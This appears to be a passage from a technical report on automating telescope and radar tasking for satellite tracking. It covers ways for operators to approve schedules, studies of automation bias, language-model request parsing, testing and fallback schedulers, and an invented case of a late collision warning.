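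This is a good list of features that a buyer could turn into acceptance criteria, but it records what seven or eight people expected to want, and three of them were helping develop the system. Nobody measured whether the features made operators trust MACHINA more, or whether operators trusted it only when they should. A preview that always looks sensible could make people stop checking. Fitzgerald and colleagues called for further interviews once MACHINA was in use, but published results from any follow-up are hard to find.

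### Approve each task, approve exceptions, or set limits

The operator who wanted final approval of the schedule may not have wanted to approve each task. A person cannot read 12,000 tasks for a ten-hour night, but can read one page listing the objectives served, the changes from the previous plan and the objects that will exceed their maximum gap. The value of that approval depends on what the page includes, because the approver will not know about neglected objects that it leaves out.

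Having an operator approve each task still makes sense where tasks are few or mistakes are hard to undo. For example, a request to a commercial supplier can reveal which satellite the customer is watching, and the customer cannot take that back. A network might send only ten such requests a night, so an operator could spend several minutes on each. Task-by-task approval is also useful in the first weeks of a new scheduler, when a record of every disagreement between the operator and the scheduler helps engineers find faults.

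Approval by exception lets ordinary tasks run and sends unusual ones to a person. The quality of the flagging rule matters more than the reviewer's diligence. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 tasks in an hour are bad. A rule that flags 80% of the bad tasks and 5% of the good ones will send the reviewer about 69 tasks, fewer than ten of them bad. At 30 seconds each, the review takes 35 minutes, and six out of seven flags are false. If the rule flags only 1% of good tasks, the reviewer gets about 21 tasks, nearly half of them bad, and needs 11 minutes. In both cases, two or three bad tasks an hour run without review.

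There also has to be a rule for when the reviewer does not answer. A satellite in low orbit may set before anyone replies, so holding the task often means losing the observation. One reasonable rule is to let a flagged task run if it uses only sensor time, and to hold it if it would reveal a customer's interest or displace the last chance to observe another object within its time limit.

In the third arrangement, people set limits in advance, let the software work within them and audit the results. The limits might be a maximum gap for every object, a cap on the time spent on alerts and a list of permitted suppliers. This arrangement is the only option when software has to react in seconds. It also suits routine catalogue work, because the next pass can usually make up for a poor choice.

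Its weak point is the audit, because random checks are good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If an auditor checks 200 random tasks from a day of 28,800, and 1% of tasks have a fault, the chance of finding at least one faulty task is 87%. If the fault affects one task in a thousand, or about 29 a day, the chance is only 18%. Auditors should also check the worst-served objects, where a rare fault that repeatedly affects the same satellite would show up.

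Buyers have started to ask for all three levels of human involvement in the same product. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, sought AI software to identify space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, quotes its request for alerts that support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". Each alert should include a confidence score, and results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. A ten-second human review would take at least twice as long as the processing before it. That delay may well be justified before a warning goes to a commander, but not before a telescope makes a 40-second follow-up observation.

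### How well people check a machine

All of these arrangements assume that a person who looks at a bad recommendation will notice that it is bad. Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that people often don't. No published experiment seems to have tested people supervising a sensor scheduler.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the instruments were reliable.

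Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced.

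Complacency means watching a system less closely because it normally works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when its reliability kept changing. The complacency disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only job. A reviewer who also answers the phone, writes notices and talks to suppliers is likely to miss more than one who only reviews, which is an argument for giving people fewer things to approve.

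Skills can also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced and the study covered a period of months, while a sensor crew might go for years without building a schedule by hand.

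None of these percentages should be used in a safety calculation for a tracking network. A student in a simulator has different training and motives from an operator who watches for threats, and one bad observation does far less harm than a missed cancer. In one respect, though, a scheduling error is harder to catch, because the students had instruments that contradicted the computer, while a reviewer who sees only a proposed task has nothing to compare it with. The most serious error, an object that nobody is observing, does not appear in a list of tasks. The weather, history and revisit figures that MACHINA's users asked for would give reviewers independent information to check the schedule against.

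Joint Commercial Operations also worried about complacency, but as a result of false alarms. Its 2025 list of gaps includes automatic alerts for changes in a satellite's brightness, radio signals or radar echo, and it wanted false alarms kept under control "to reduce operator complacency". People who get many false alarms learn to ignore alarms. Better filtering helps with that, but it may worsen the complacency of people who stop looking for failures because their system hardly ever fails.

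For the filtering, the cell suggested comparing a suspicious brightness reading with what the same sensor usually reports from the same hemisphere and lighting angle. It gave no figure for an acceptable rate of false alarms. A buyer should set a limit per shift, because a rate that sounds low per observation can still produce enough false alarms to occupy an operator all night. The cell also did not see human checking as a safeguard in itself, and described its manual checks for missing data as "prone to error".

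A network can test its reviewers by mixing a few deliberately bad tasks into the approval queue, with a block that stops them from reaching a sensor. If reviewers catch 15 out of 20, their true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 90%, which is a wide range but better than assuming 100%. The test also keeps reviewers alert, because they see bad tasks more often. Building one night's schedule by hand every few months, without sending it out, would help them keep their scheduling skills.

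### Explaining a schedule

Operators wanted to know where a schedule came from, and an optimiser can be used to calculate an explanation that they can check. If someone asks why sensor 1 is not observing object A, the software forces that observation into the plan and solves the problem again. In the earlier example with two sensors and two objects, the total drops from 17 to 10 because sensor 2 can observe only object A and is left idle.

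If the scheduler left out an observation because it was impossible, the software should name the limit that ruled it out, such as twilight or a closed dome. If the observation was possible and would have barely affected the rest of the schedule, the operator can request it.

A language model can put such an answer into readable sentences, but it should not supply the reasons. If asked why a plan changed, it can write a fluent paragraph about cloud over Hawaii even if there was none. *AstroMind* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can infer why a spacecraft moved, was created because of this problem. It argues in its introduction that without tests grounded in physics, nobody can tell reasoning from "confabulating plausible-sounding nonsense". An explanation of a schedule is easier to check than a judgement of intent because the solver's log contains the facts. The assistant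 should quote the log entries it relied on.

### Language-model assistants that write the request

The most obvious use of a language model here is to turn an operator's sentence into a structured objective, which Fitzgerald and colleagues mention as a possible addition to MACHINA. *Enabling On-Premises Large Language Models for Space Traffic Management* (De Alba, 2025) tested this with models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, since security rules often forbid sending requests to an outside service. Like MACHINA, the software goes from objectives to intents to a scheduler, although the paper does not mention MACHINA by name.

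The model first classifies the request as one of nine types of objective, then fills in the fields for that type, such as targets, sensors, times and priority. An ordinary program checks that every required field is present and has the right type of value. If the check fails, the software prompts the model again or repairs simple errors, such as a missing bracket. A message that passes is then broken down and scheduled.

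De Alba tried 405 written requests. The second column below covers only requests where the model chose the right type and produced a valid message.

| Model | Right type of objective | Fields filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) | 100% | 98.8% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Falcon3-7B, compressed to save memory | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| Granite-2B | 70.1% | 89.0% |
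| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 98.6% |

Llama's 98.6% looks impressive until one works out that it rests on about three requests. The top row needs care as well. An objective had 15.9 fields on average, so if errors were independent, the chance of getting a whole request right would be

$$0.988^{15.9}\approx 0.83$$

About one request in six would contain a mistake. For Falcon3-7B, only about 37% of requests would be fully correct, counting errors in the type. The real figures should be better because mistakes probably cluster in difficult requests. However, De Alba reports results only for individual fields, although an operator needs to know how often the whole request is correct.

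These models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so the error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. The most common was leaving out a field. If the field is optional, the request goes through without a limit that the operator asked for. Some models also invented plausible start times, apparently because they confused the times of the whole objective with those of an intent within it. A format check cannot catch this error because the invented times are correctly formatted.

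Every request in the test was meant to be unambiguous, but real requests are often ambiguous. De Alba's sample prompt asks for a "36 hour plan" that starts at 15:30 one day and ends at 22:30 the next, which is 31 hours. The 36 hours may be a separate setting, but a careful colleague would ask. "Tonight" could mean local time or universal time, and "the same satellite as yesterday" could mean different satellites depending on who was on shift. The test did not examine whether the system asks for clarification or whether repeating a request gives the same result.

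The safest remedy is to show the operator the completed request before it is sent. Ordinary software should produce this display from the message itself, because a summary written by the assistant may describe what the operator asked for while the message contains something else. The display should highlight any value the operator did not state, and a preview of the observations would expose errors such as a start time on the wrong day. The operator confirms only one objective, which may generate hundreds of tasks, so spending 30 seconds to check it is reasonable.

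Joint Commercial Operations, whose staff typed notices to other command centres by hand, proposed a similar division for that task. An AI tool could draft each notice, and an operator would review it and make small changes. Automation bias applies here too, since the operator may skim a well-written draft.

### What assistants were doing by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, training courses covered assistants of this kind. AMOS Conference's *AMOS 2026 Program* (2026) lists a half-day class on building voice-controlled AI agents for orbit and image-simulation software, and one on sensor scheduling with limited resources. Voice control adds another way for an object number to be entered incorrectly.

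The clearest case of language-model agents running real telescopes is in astronomy. *StarWhisper Telescope* (2024) describes agents that plan observations, control the instruments and analyse the images for ten amateur telescopes that search nearby galaxies for supernovae. The 2024 version reports 90% less human intervention, and the abstract of the later version repeats the claim without the number. The agents found real supernovae, but galaxies stay in the same place from night to night, and a missed observation rarely affects anyone's safety.

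Researchers have begun to test agents on planning itself. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) gives them problems such as assigning up to 1,970 tasks to as many as 28 satellites over 12 hours. It notes that good solvers already exist for individual problems of this kind. An assistant that passes the problem to such a solver is easier to audit than one that writes the schedule itself.

*A Semantic Agent Architecture for Sensor Fusion in Multi-Sensor Space Debris Tracking* (2026) suggests that a single AI engine could combine sensor data, manage resources, interpret anomalies and plan missions, but it tested only the combining of sensor data, on generated scenarios. Using one model for all these tasks makes oversight harder, because if it misidentifies the satellite the operator meant, it could task the wrong sensor, misinterpret the result and then produce convincing explanations for both.

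### How much more to hand over

People who run large satellite fleets make the strongest case for delegation. SatNews (2026) quotes Canning, a speaker from the satellite company Eutelsat, on planning to go from "50-plus operators down to five". Canning said government customers dismissed the idea that so few people could manage so many satellites, "although we've been doing it for three years". In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026), a former chief technology officer of the satellite company SES, argues more generally that he expects fleets to become too large for people to run in the old way, and asks whether the industry will let AI help.

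Lt. Gen. David Miller, then head of Space Operations Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops* that the Space Force will have to use all the machine learning it can to work at the speed it needs, and that it should bring in AI tools "when they are ready". Interviews with MACHINA's users also suggest a need to reduce workload, since several wanted software that needs fewer and shorter observations.

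Flying a fleet is different from watching other people's satellites, however. Eutelsat's five operators learn quickly when something is wrong because the company's own satellites send back data on their condition, whereas a tracking network receives nothing from a satellite it has stopped observing.

The argument for caution that bears most directly on scheduling comes from a debate about weapons. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* summarises a paper on language-model agents that choose which data to show, which sensors to trust and how to carry out a commander's intent. A person who decides at the end, it argues, is reasoning about a picture that the machine has already put together. Sensor tasking comes even earlier in that process. If no telescope observed a satellite overnight, the commander has no evidence about it in the morning, and approving each later step does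 not bring the evidence back. (Who then answers for the gap is partly a legal matter.)

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* proposes setting rules in advance for decisions that must be made too quickly for people to make them. Its example is a warning satellite with seconds to avoid an attacker. The essay attributes the problem to signal delay, but a signal takes only about a quarter of a second to reach geostationary orbit and return. Most of the delay would come from people deciding what to do, and clear rules can shorten that time.

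These positions mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Letting the scheduler choose the next observation is easy to defend. A mistake wastes a minute or so, the next pass usually offers another chance, and nobody can review 1,200 choices an hour. The case for letting it set priorities is much weaker. Priorities change only a few times a day, so a person has time to set them, and a wrong one can leave a satellite unobserved for weeks. The same goes for the maximum gaps, the flagging rules and the list of suppliers who may receive requests.

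Staffing should be based on the busiest night rather than the average one. A specialist quoted in Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit*, a supplier's article on satellite fleets, suggests sizing the team for the moment when the most satellites need attention at short notice. If a break-up raises the number of flagged tasks from 60 to 600 an hour, and each takes 30 seconds to review, one reviewer can handle 120 an hour. The network then needs either four more reviewers on call or a rule written in advance for the 480 tasks an hour that would go unreviewed.

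## Testing the system and watching it in service

Operators cannot stage a break-up or a hostile launch to test their scheduler, so most evidence about rare events has to come from simulation. Live tests are more realistic, but they are slow and can cause the network to miss real observations. It makes sense to start with tests that cannot harm the network and to give the scheduler control gradually.

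| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether the software reads real data, keeps up and produces feasible plans | What an observation that nobody made would have found |
| Simulation | How each choice affects later ones, including in rare events | Errors in the simulator's assumptions |
| Running beside the current scheduler without control | How the software copes with live data, including late and missing messages | Whether its own choices would keep the catalogue accurate |
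| Limited control | Real results on some sensors or objects | What happens when the whole network depends on it |
| Full use | Real results everywhere | Its response to events that have not happened yet |

### From recordings to real sensors

In a replay, engineers feed the scheduler last month's data as if it were arriving now. The recording contains only the observations that the old scheduler ordered. If the new scheduler makes the same choice 30% of the time, engineers know the outcomes of those choices and have to guess the outcomes of the other 70%.

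Calibration satellites can fill part of the gap because they rarely manoeuvre and precise data on their orbits are available. Engineers can therefore work out whether a telescope would have had one in view, even if nobody looked. Joint Commercial Operations uses such satellites to check its sensors' accuracy, but in June 2025 it lacked access to enough of them to keep every sensor calibrated.

A less obvious weakness of running the new scheduler beside the old one is that the old scheduler's observations keep the catalogue up to date, so the new one always starts from orbits it did nothing to maintain. A scheduler that would lose 500 objects in a month if it were in charge can look fine for a year in this kind of trial.

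The trial should still be long, because a few weeks could miss the eclipse season around an equinox and would probably miss a major geomagnetic storm. The nearly year-long trial of ATLAS focused on whether it could deliver the old system's capabilities, according to Space Systems Command's *US Space Force's ATLAS System Achieves Operational Acceptance*. Matching the old system is a reasonable minimum, but comparing the two will not reveal objects that both neglect.

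A trial with limited control gives the first direct evidence of results, and its design largely determines how long it must run. Suppose the current scheduler misses 20% of revisits, the new one would miss 17%, and cloud gives the nightly miss rate a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. If one telescope alternates between the schedulers, the trial will need about 350 nights to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

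Testing with two similar telescopes at one site takes far less time, because cloud affects both. Each scheduler runs one telescope, and the crew swaps the schedulers every night. If the difference between the telescopes varies by only four points, about 14 nights are enough. Each scheduler needs its own randomly chosen half of the objects, since otherwise one will benefit from the other's observations.

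### MACHINA in a simulated network

Harris and colleagues tested MACHINA by connecting the software to simulated telescopes. They used the same build that runs in live deployments, so the test covered the real program and not a model of it. The test ran in a closed loop:

1. MACHINA sends a task to a simulated telescope, using a standard interface that also works with real ones.
2. A simulation engine, which keeps a single clock for every part of the test, works out what the telescope would see.
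3. An image generator called SatSim produces the picture, including stars, noise and any object in view.
4. MACHINA processes the picture, tries to match any detection to the catalogue and updates the orbit.
5. MACHINA uses the new orbit to plan its next task.

In a simulation, the testers know the true position of every object because they set it. They can also replace one component with an idealised version to see how much the real one hurts performance.

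The first group of measures covers sensor data. It includes the share of visible objects that the software detects, the share of detections that are real, and how often the software matches a track to the right object. A detection more than five pixels from the true position counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The second group covers orbit data, including its shelf life and the accuracy of its stated uncertainty. In this scenario, it also covers whether the software identifies the satellite in danger and how soon. The third group covers tasking, including the time taken to acquire the new object and the average gap between observations.

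Harris and colleagues tested MACHINA on an anti-satellite launch scenario, in which an unknown object appeared in low orbit and climbed to geostationary altitude in roughly ten hours. They gave MACHINA some noisy initial observations and ran ten versions of the scenario, using telescopes at one to six sites.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time to the first scheduled collection | 8.36 minutes |
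| Average number of collections scheduled | 62 per run, about one every ten minutes |
| Measurements while the object was in low orbit | None in any run |
| Predictions of a close approach to another satellite | None, for lack of data |
| Local shelf life of the first orbit | 10 to 628 minutes, median 39 |
| Global shelf life of the first orbit | Zero in nine runs, 80 minutes in the other |
| Covariance of the first orbit | Not available, because the method does not calculate one |

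MACHINA would have passed a test of the scheduler alone, because it responded quickly and kept finding feasible tasks. In the closed loop, however, those tasks produced nothing while the object was in low orbit. MACHINA's planning did not account for whether that type of telescope could measure something moving so fast. The exposure time might have to be accurate to hundredths of a second, and the right value would change as the object climbed. MACHINA also planned to use telescopes at other sites, but the first orbit estimate was rarely accurate enough for them.

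Harris and colleagues plan to add radar or other radio sensors to the tests, and they recommend a follow-up by the original sensor within ten minutes. They note that the average first collection, at 8.36 minutes, came before the shortest local shelf life ran out. But some first collections may still have come too late, and they do not give the time for each run or state whether the original sensor made the first collection. The figure also measures when MACHINA scheduled a collection, which is easier than acquiring the object.

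All ten runs began on 23 September 2023, so they covered one season and one phase of the Moon. The test was meant to guide work on a feature that MACHINA did not yet have, and it was worthwhile for that purpose, but it is weak evidence of how MACHINA performs on its ordinary work.

### Why parts that pass separately can fail together

Suppose satellites A and B are close together, and the software attributes a track of B to A. The next update moves A's estimated orbit towards B. The scheduler then points a telescope at A's new predicted position, and the telescope detects B almost exactly there. The software accepts the match and reduces A's uncertainty, so A's catalogue entry appears more accurate even though nobody is now observing A.

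Each component worked correctly, apart from one wrong match. The orbit software fitted the data it received, and the scheduler pointed the telescope at the catalogued position. A test of the matching software alone would probably use correct orbits, so it would not show how one mistake makes the next more likely.

If $a$ is the error rate after a correct match and $b$ the rate after a wrong one, the long-run share of wrong matches is

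$$w=\frac{a}{1+a-b}$$

With $a=1\%$ and $b=80\%$, $w$ is about 4.8%. The component test would show a 1% error rate, but the working system would make nearly five times as many wrong matches. These errors would also come in runs averaging five matches, which is much worse for custody than the same number of isolated errors.

### What 300 successful tests prove

If a system fails in a share $p$ of scenarios, the chance that it passes 300 independent ones is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from

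$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

If a system passes every test in a large set, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 successes without a failure. Ten successes, the number of runs in the MACHINA test, would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% by the exact calculation.

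Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the event happens. With nearly 600 launches and re-entries in six months, as at Mission Delta 2, it would mean about six failures.

The calculation requires independent scenarios. If a supplier takes ten launches and runs each 30 times with slightly different noise, the 300 runs may provide little more evidence than ten tests would. The calculation also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. The trained policy VISTA did well on familiar orbits but badly on unfamiliar inclinations, a weakness that no number of successful tests on familiar orbits would have revealed.

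Fixing a fault and repeating the same 300 scenarios does not restore the guarantee either, because the developers have now seen those scenarios. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a separate set of test data that developers never receive, including examples unlike the training data. A scheduler's buyer can withhold a set of scenarios in the same way.

Random scenarios are also inefficient for finding rare faults. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assessing average and worst-case performance separately, since learned models can fail suddenly between two conditions that both passed. To find such failures, testers use each result to choose a harder test. For a scheduler, they might move two satellites closer together until the matching fails, then add cloud. This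 search can find faults in 50 runs that 3,000 random runs would miss, but it does not give a failure rate.

### Which official guidance applies

There seems to be no published official guidance specifically on testing AI for sensor tasking. The American military's general documents leave some gaps, depending on the kind of scheduler.

An optimiser mostly needs ordinary software testing, and the Department of Defense guidebook treats programs built from human-written rules the same way. Schedulers trained by reinforcement learning have the greatest need for new test methods. The guidebook covers them briefly, with more guidance to follow. The Department of Defense manual sets no procedure for them, because it expressly excludes both reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods mature.

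The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically, but not tools that only advise people. It would presumably cover software that points telescopes by itself, but might not cover the same software if a person approves its plan.

Two ideas in that guidebook suit sensor tasking, whether or not it falls within the guidebook's formal scope. One is to approve a system task by task. A network's operators might first let a scheduler handle routine debris, then planned manoeuvres, and add unexpected launches only after separate tests. The other is to keep testing after acceptance, because many serious failures are too rare to appear before then. This includes running difficult simulated scenarios on the version in service and monitoring its everyday results.

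### What to watch every day

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed revisits by object class | Share of required revisits missed, divided into no view, no task and failed attempt |
| Forecast against actual success | Average stated chance of success minus the actual rate, for each sensor |
| Objects never chosen | Objects with a good observation window but no task in the past week |
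| Override rate | Share of tasks that operators changed or cancelled, with the reason |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Share of objects, sensors and conditions outside those in training or testing |

Missed revisits should be tracked by class of object, because an overall average may barely change when a small class is badly neglected. In a catalogue of 20,000 objects with equal revisit requirements, a class of 200 could go from missing 2% of its revisits to missing half, and the overall rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.5%. The classes should reflect orbit, size and priority, because a fault may affect only, for example, small objects in high orbits.

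The list of objects never chosen should come from the catalogue and the observation windows, not from the scheduler's records, because those records may omit objects that the scheduler discarded before ranking the candidates.

When operators override the scheduler more often, the scheduler may be getting worse or the mission may have changed. Operators who almost never override it may be satisfied with its choices or may have stopped checking them. Comparing the overridden tasks with what operators chose instead helps distinguish these cases, at least where a later observation shows which choice was better.

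Checking the range of each input separately will catch a new type of orbit but miss a new combination of familiar inputs. For example, a policy's training data may include small objects and high orbits but no small objects in high orbits. The software should therefore also measure how far each case is from the nearest training examples. This check matters less for an optimiser, although unusual inputs can still slow its search or fall outside what engineers tested.

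### Alarms for sensor outages

Joint Commercial Operations called the manual dashboard checks "prone to error", which is a good argument for automatic alarms. If staff check every three hours, an outage lasts an hour and a half on average before anyone notices. A telescope with one task a minute would waste 90 tasks in that time.

The cell wanted automatic alerts when a data feed stopped and when it came back, advance notice of planned outages, and a warning when data volume departed from its usual trend. The alerts had to appear where operators could not overlook them, such as in a pop-up or the operations chat. They also had to feed into sensor planning so that a person or the software could change the plan.

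Regular status messages, or heartbeats, show that a computer is running, but the telescope may be pointing at a closed dome. Joint Commercial Operations therefore also measures whether data arrive when a sensor reports that it is working.

A scheduler that forecasts the chance of success can provide a better alarm. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of eight failures in a row is $0.4^8$, or 0.07%. With 20 sensors making 600 attempts each per night, an alarm set at eight failures in a row would still produce nearly five false alarms a night. Waiting for 12 failures cuts this to about one every eight nights and still detects a dead telescope within 12 minutes.

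Cloud will trigger the same alarm as an equipment fault, because it also makes observation attempts fail together. The scheduler should move the tasks elsewhere in either case, but a camera at the site can show whether cloud is the cause, so that a technician isn't sent unnecessarily.

Some faults corrupt the data without interrupting it. If a telescope's clock is wrong by a tenth of a second, its measurements of a satellite in low orbit will be off by about 760 metres along the track. Regular observations of calibration satellites can reveal such errors before they spread through the catalogue.

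### When to fall back to a simpler scheduler

The Department of Defense guidebook describes an arrangement called runtime assurance. A learned model runs alongside a less capable but more dependable one, and a separate monitor decides which to use. The guidebook suggests four questions for the monitor, which translate fairly easily to sensor tasking:

- Is the network in a state that was rare or absent in training? After a storm, 40% of the catalogue might be overdue for observation.
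- Are the inputs outside the range used in development? The network might have added its first sensor in orbit.
- Is the output unlike anything the model produced in training? It might send half of the sensors to one object.
- Would a tiny change in the inputs change the output sharply?

The fourth question needs some care because a tiny change can harmlessly reverse the choice between two objects of almost equal value. The monitor should compare the values of the two schedules and react only if they differ substantially.

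With any type of scheduler, the system should switch away from the main scheduler automatically under certain conditions, such as when a schedule fails the independent feasibility check, no new schedule arrives by the deadline, or catalogue or sensor data is older than a set limit. Slower problems can go to a person, for example when one class of objects has missed too many revisits for three nights running. A person should also approve the return to the main scheduler, because an automatic return could make the network switch back and forth all night. If the trouble affects only one sensor or region, the rest of the network can carry on as before.

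The simpler scheduler must not depend on the same faulty data. If wrong matches have corrupted the catalogue, a rule that ranks objects by their catalogued uncertainty will also rank them wrongly. The network should keep a recent, checked copy of the catalogue and a basic observing list that each site can follow on its own.

Testers also have to try the fallback under the conditions where the network would use it. A simple rule may work well on a quiet night, but the monitor is most likely to switch to it during a storm or after a break-up. Runtime assurance adds its own failures, such as a monitor that reacts too late or a handover that loses tasks, so testers need to test the combination as well as each scheduler.

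Removing the old scheduler as soon as the new one passes its tests is risky. According to Ayre, the Space Force was already using ATLAS operationally while planning SPADOC's retirement.

### Rehearsing the switch

Handovers between people and software are easy to get wrong, even after a formal safety review. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, which experts analysed after the required safety checks but before the flight test. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might not have worked. The method considers what happens if a command is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and an observing task can fail in all of these ways.

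Planning at Joint Commercial Operations already includes rehearsal drills, procedure reviews and software checks, according to Joint Commercial Operations' *Mission Essential Tasks*. A fallback drill could follow the same pattern, first in simulation and then every few months on a quiet night:

1. Stop the main scheduler, or give it old data, without telling the shift exactly when.
2. Record how long it takes for the alarm to sound and for every sensor to receive a valid task from the fallback.
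3. Run the fallback for the whole night and count the missed revisits in each class. A drill of ten minutes would show that the switch works, but not that the network can manage without its main scheduler.
4. Have the night shift make the decisions, using only the instructions and authority it would normally have.
5. Restart the main scheduler and check that it has received the night's observations. Otherwise it may order them all again. A policy with a memory, such as VISTA, also needs a reset or a tested way to catch up, because its memory still describes the network as it was before the drill.

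## Assigning responsibility for what is and is not observed

A sensor schedule determines which satellites people have recent evidence about. When nobody observes an object, its catalogue entry stays on the screen while the object drifts from its recorded orbit. An analyst who reads "no manoeuvre detected" may conclude that the satellite stayed on course, even though no sensor observed it.

Collision screening based on an outdated orbit can miss a real close approach and report one that will not happen. TraCSS, the US civil space traffic service, compares the predicted positions of catalogued objects. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026), TraCSS reports a close approach to a satellite at an altitude of 500 to 750 km only if the other object comes within 0.4 km vertically and 25 km in the other two directions. If a satellite at 550 km speeds up by one metre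 per second, the far side of its orbit rises by about 3.7 km, about nine times the vertical limit.

Missing observations can also lead analysts to misjudge intent. Suppose a satellite is found 30 km from a military satellite after a night without data. It may have made one burn straight towards the military satellite, or it may be passing by during a slow, routine relocation. Observations from that night would have helped to distinguish the two, and without them analysts may rely on what they already suspected.

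### A late warning, from start to finish

In this invented case, Alder is a working satellite at 550 km whose owner does not share its manoeuvre plans. Birch belongs to another company and crosses Alder's orbit. Cedar is a high-priority satellite unrelated to either. The case is set in winter, and all times are in universal time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30 | A radar observes Alder on its predicted path |
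| 20:00 | Alder speeds up by 1 m/s, and only its owner knows |
| 21:20 | Software attributes another satellite's track to Cedar and raises a false manoeuvre alert |
| 21:22 | The scheduler gives Alder's 21:35 radar slot to a search for Cedar, and asks a commercial radar to observe Alder at 23:10 |
| 23:10 | The commercial radar is out of order, and no failure message arrives |
| 06:00 | A radar waiting on Alder's predicted path detects it 14 seconds late |
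| 09:00 | After two more tracks, the catalogue has a good new orbit |
| 10:30 | Screening predicts that Alder will pass 200 metres from Birch at 15:00 |

A radar observation at 21:35 would have shown Alder about 17 km behind its predicted position. TraCSS screens working satellites about every four hours, so if the new orbit had then been ready by 01:00, the 02:30 run would have given Birch's operator twelve and a half hours' notice. Instead, the runs at 22:30, 02:30 and 06:30 all used the old orbit, and the operator got four and a half hours' notice, less than the six hours its team normally needs to plan an avoidance manoeuvre. The team skipped some checks and moved Birch in time, and the satellites passed safely.

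Alder's maximum allowed gap between observations was 12 hours and the actual gap was 11.5 hours, so nobody broke a revisit requirement and the network's daily report would show nothing wrong.

### Who decided what

| Party | Decision | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that set the priorities | Gave Alder a 12-hour maximum gap | A shorter gap for satellites that manoeuvre often |
| Developer | Let one doubtful match displace an observation, and counted the commercial request as certain to succeed | A quick second look at Cedar, and a realistic success rate |
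| Operator on shift | Left the new plan in place | Restoring Alder's slot, if the screen had shown the change |
| Commercial provider | Accepted a request for a broken radar and did not report the failure | Refusing the request, or reporting the failure at once |
| Birch's operator, who used the warning | Manoeuvred with fewer checks than usual | A rehearsed procedure for short notice |
| Alder's owner | Kept its planned burn private | Sharing its predicted path |

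Alder's owner could probably have prevented the delay most easily, because TraCSS also screens the paths that satellite operators submit. But the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy* (2025) only encourages operators to share predicted paths and manoeuvre plans. SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026) reports that SpaceX considers unshared orbit data the main collision hazard in low orbit.

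Several of these alternatives would each have gotten the warning out on time, so asking whose decision made the difference doesn't narrow the list much. It is more useful to ask what each party could have known when it decided.

Suppose Alder manoeuvres once every 20 days on average. The chance of a manoeuvre in an 11.5-hour gap is then about 2.4%. If commercial requests fail 30% of the time, the chance that the swap leaves a manoeuvre unseen all night is about 0.7%. If one Cedar alert in five is real, giving Cedar the slot was a reasonable choice. But a network that makes 50 such swaps a night will miss a manoeuvre about once every three nights. Most of these misses will do no harm, because no close approach follows. Whoever approved the swapping rule could have predicted that such failures would occur, although the operator on shift could not have foreseen this particular one.

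On paper, the US military assigns responsibility more simply. The 2023 Space Operations Command directive makes the squadrons that run the network "ultimately responsible for accomplishing assigned missions", and gives them overall responsibility for operations and computer programming. The commander of a joint task force had tactical control, including tasking. A commander is therefore responsible for the result whether a person or the SP Tasker chose the observation. The directive provides less guidance on suppliers, beyond requiring squadrons to evaluate their on-site contractors.

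### The records needed to reconstruct it

An investigator could not work out what happened to Alder from the final schedule, because it would simply show a search for Cedar at 21:35. The network would need to keep:

- the catalogue, sensor status, weather forecasts and alerts as they stood at 21:22, including the score of the match that set off the alert
- the software version, settings and random seed, and for a trained policy with a memory, its contents
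- the weights and maximum gaps in force, with the name of whoever approved them and the date
- the best rejected schedules with their values, and each displaced object's next observation window
- what the operator's screen showed, and every approval, override and flag that expired without an answer
- requests to outside providers, their replies, and the time when each reply was due
- each warning, with the time of the last observation behind it

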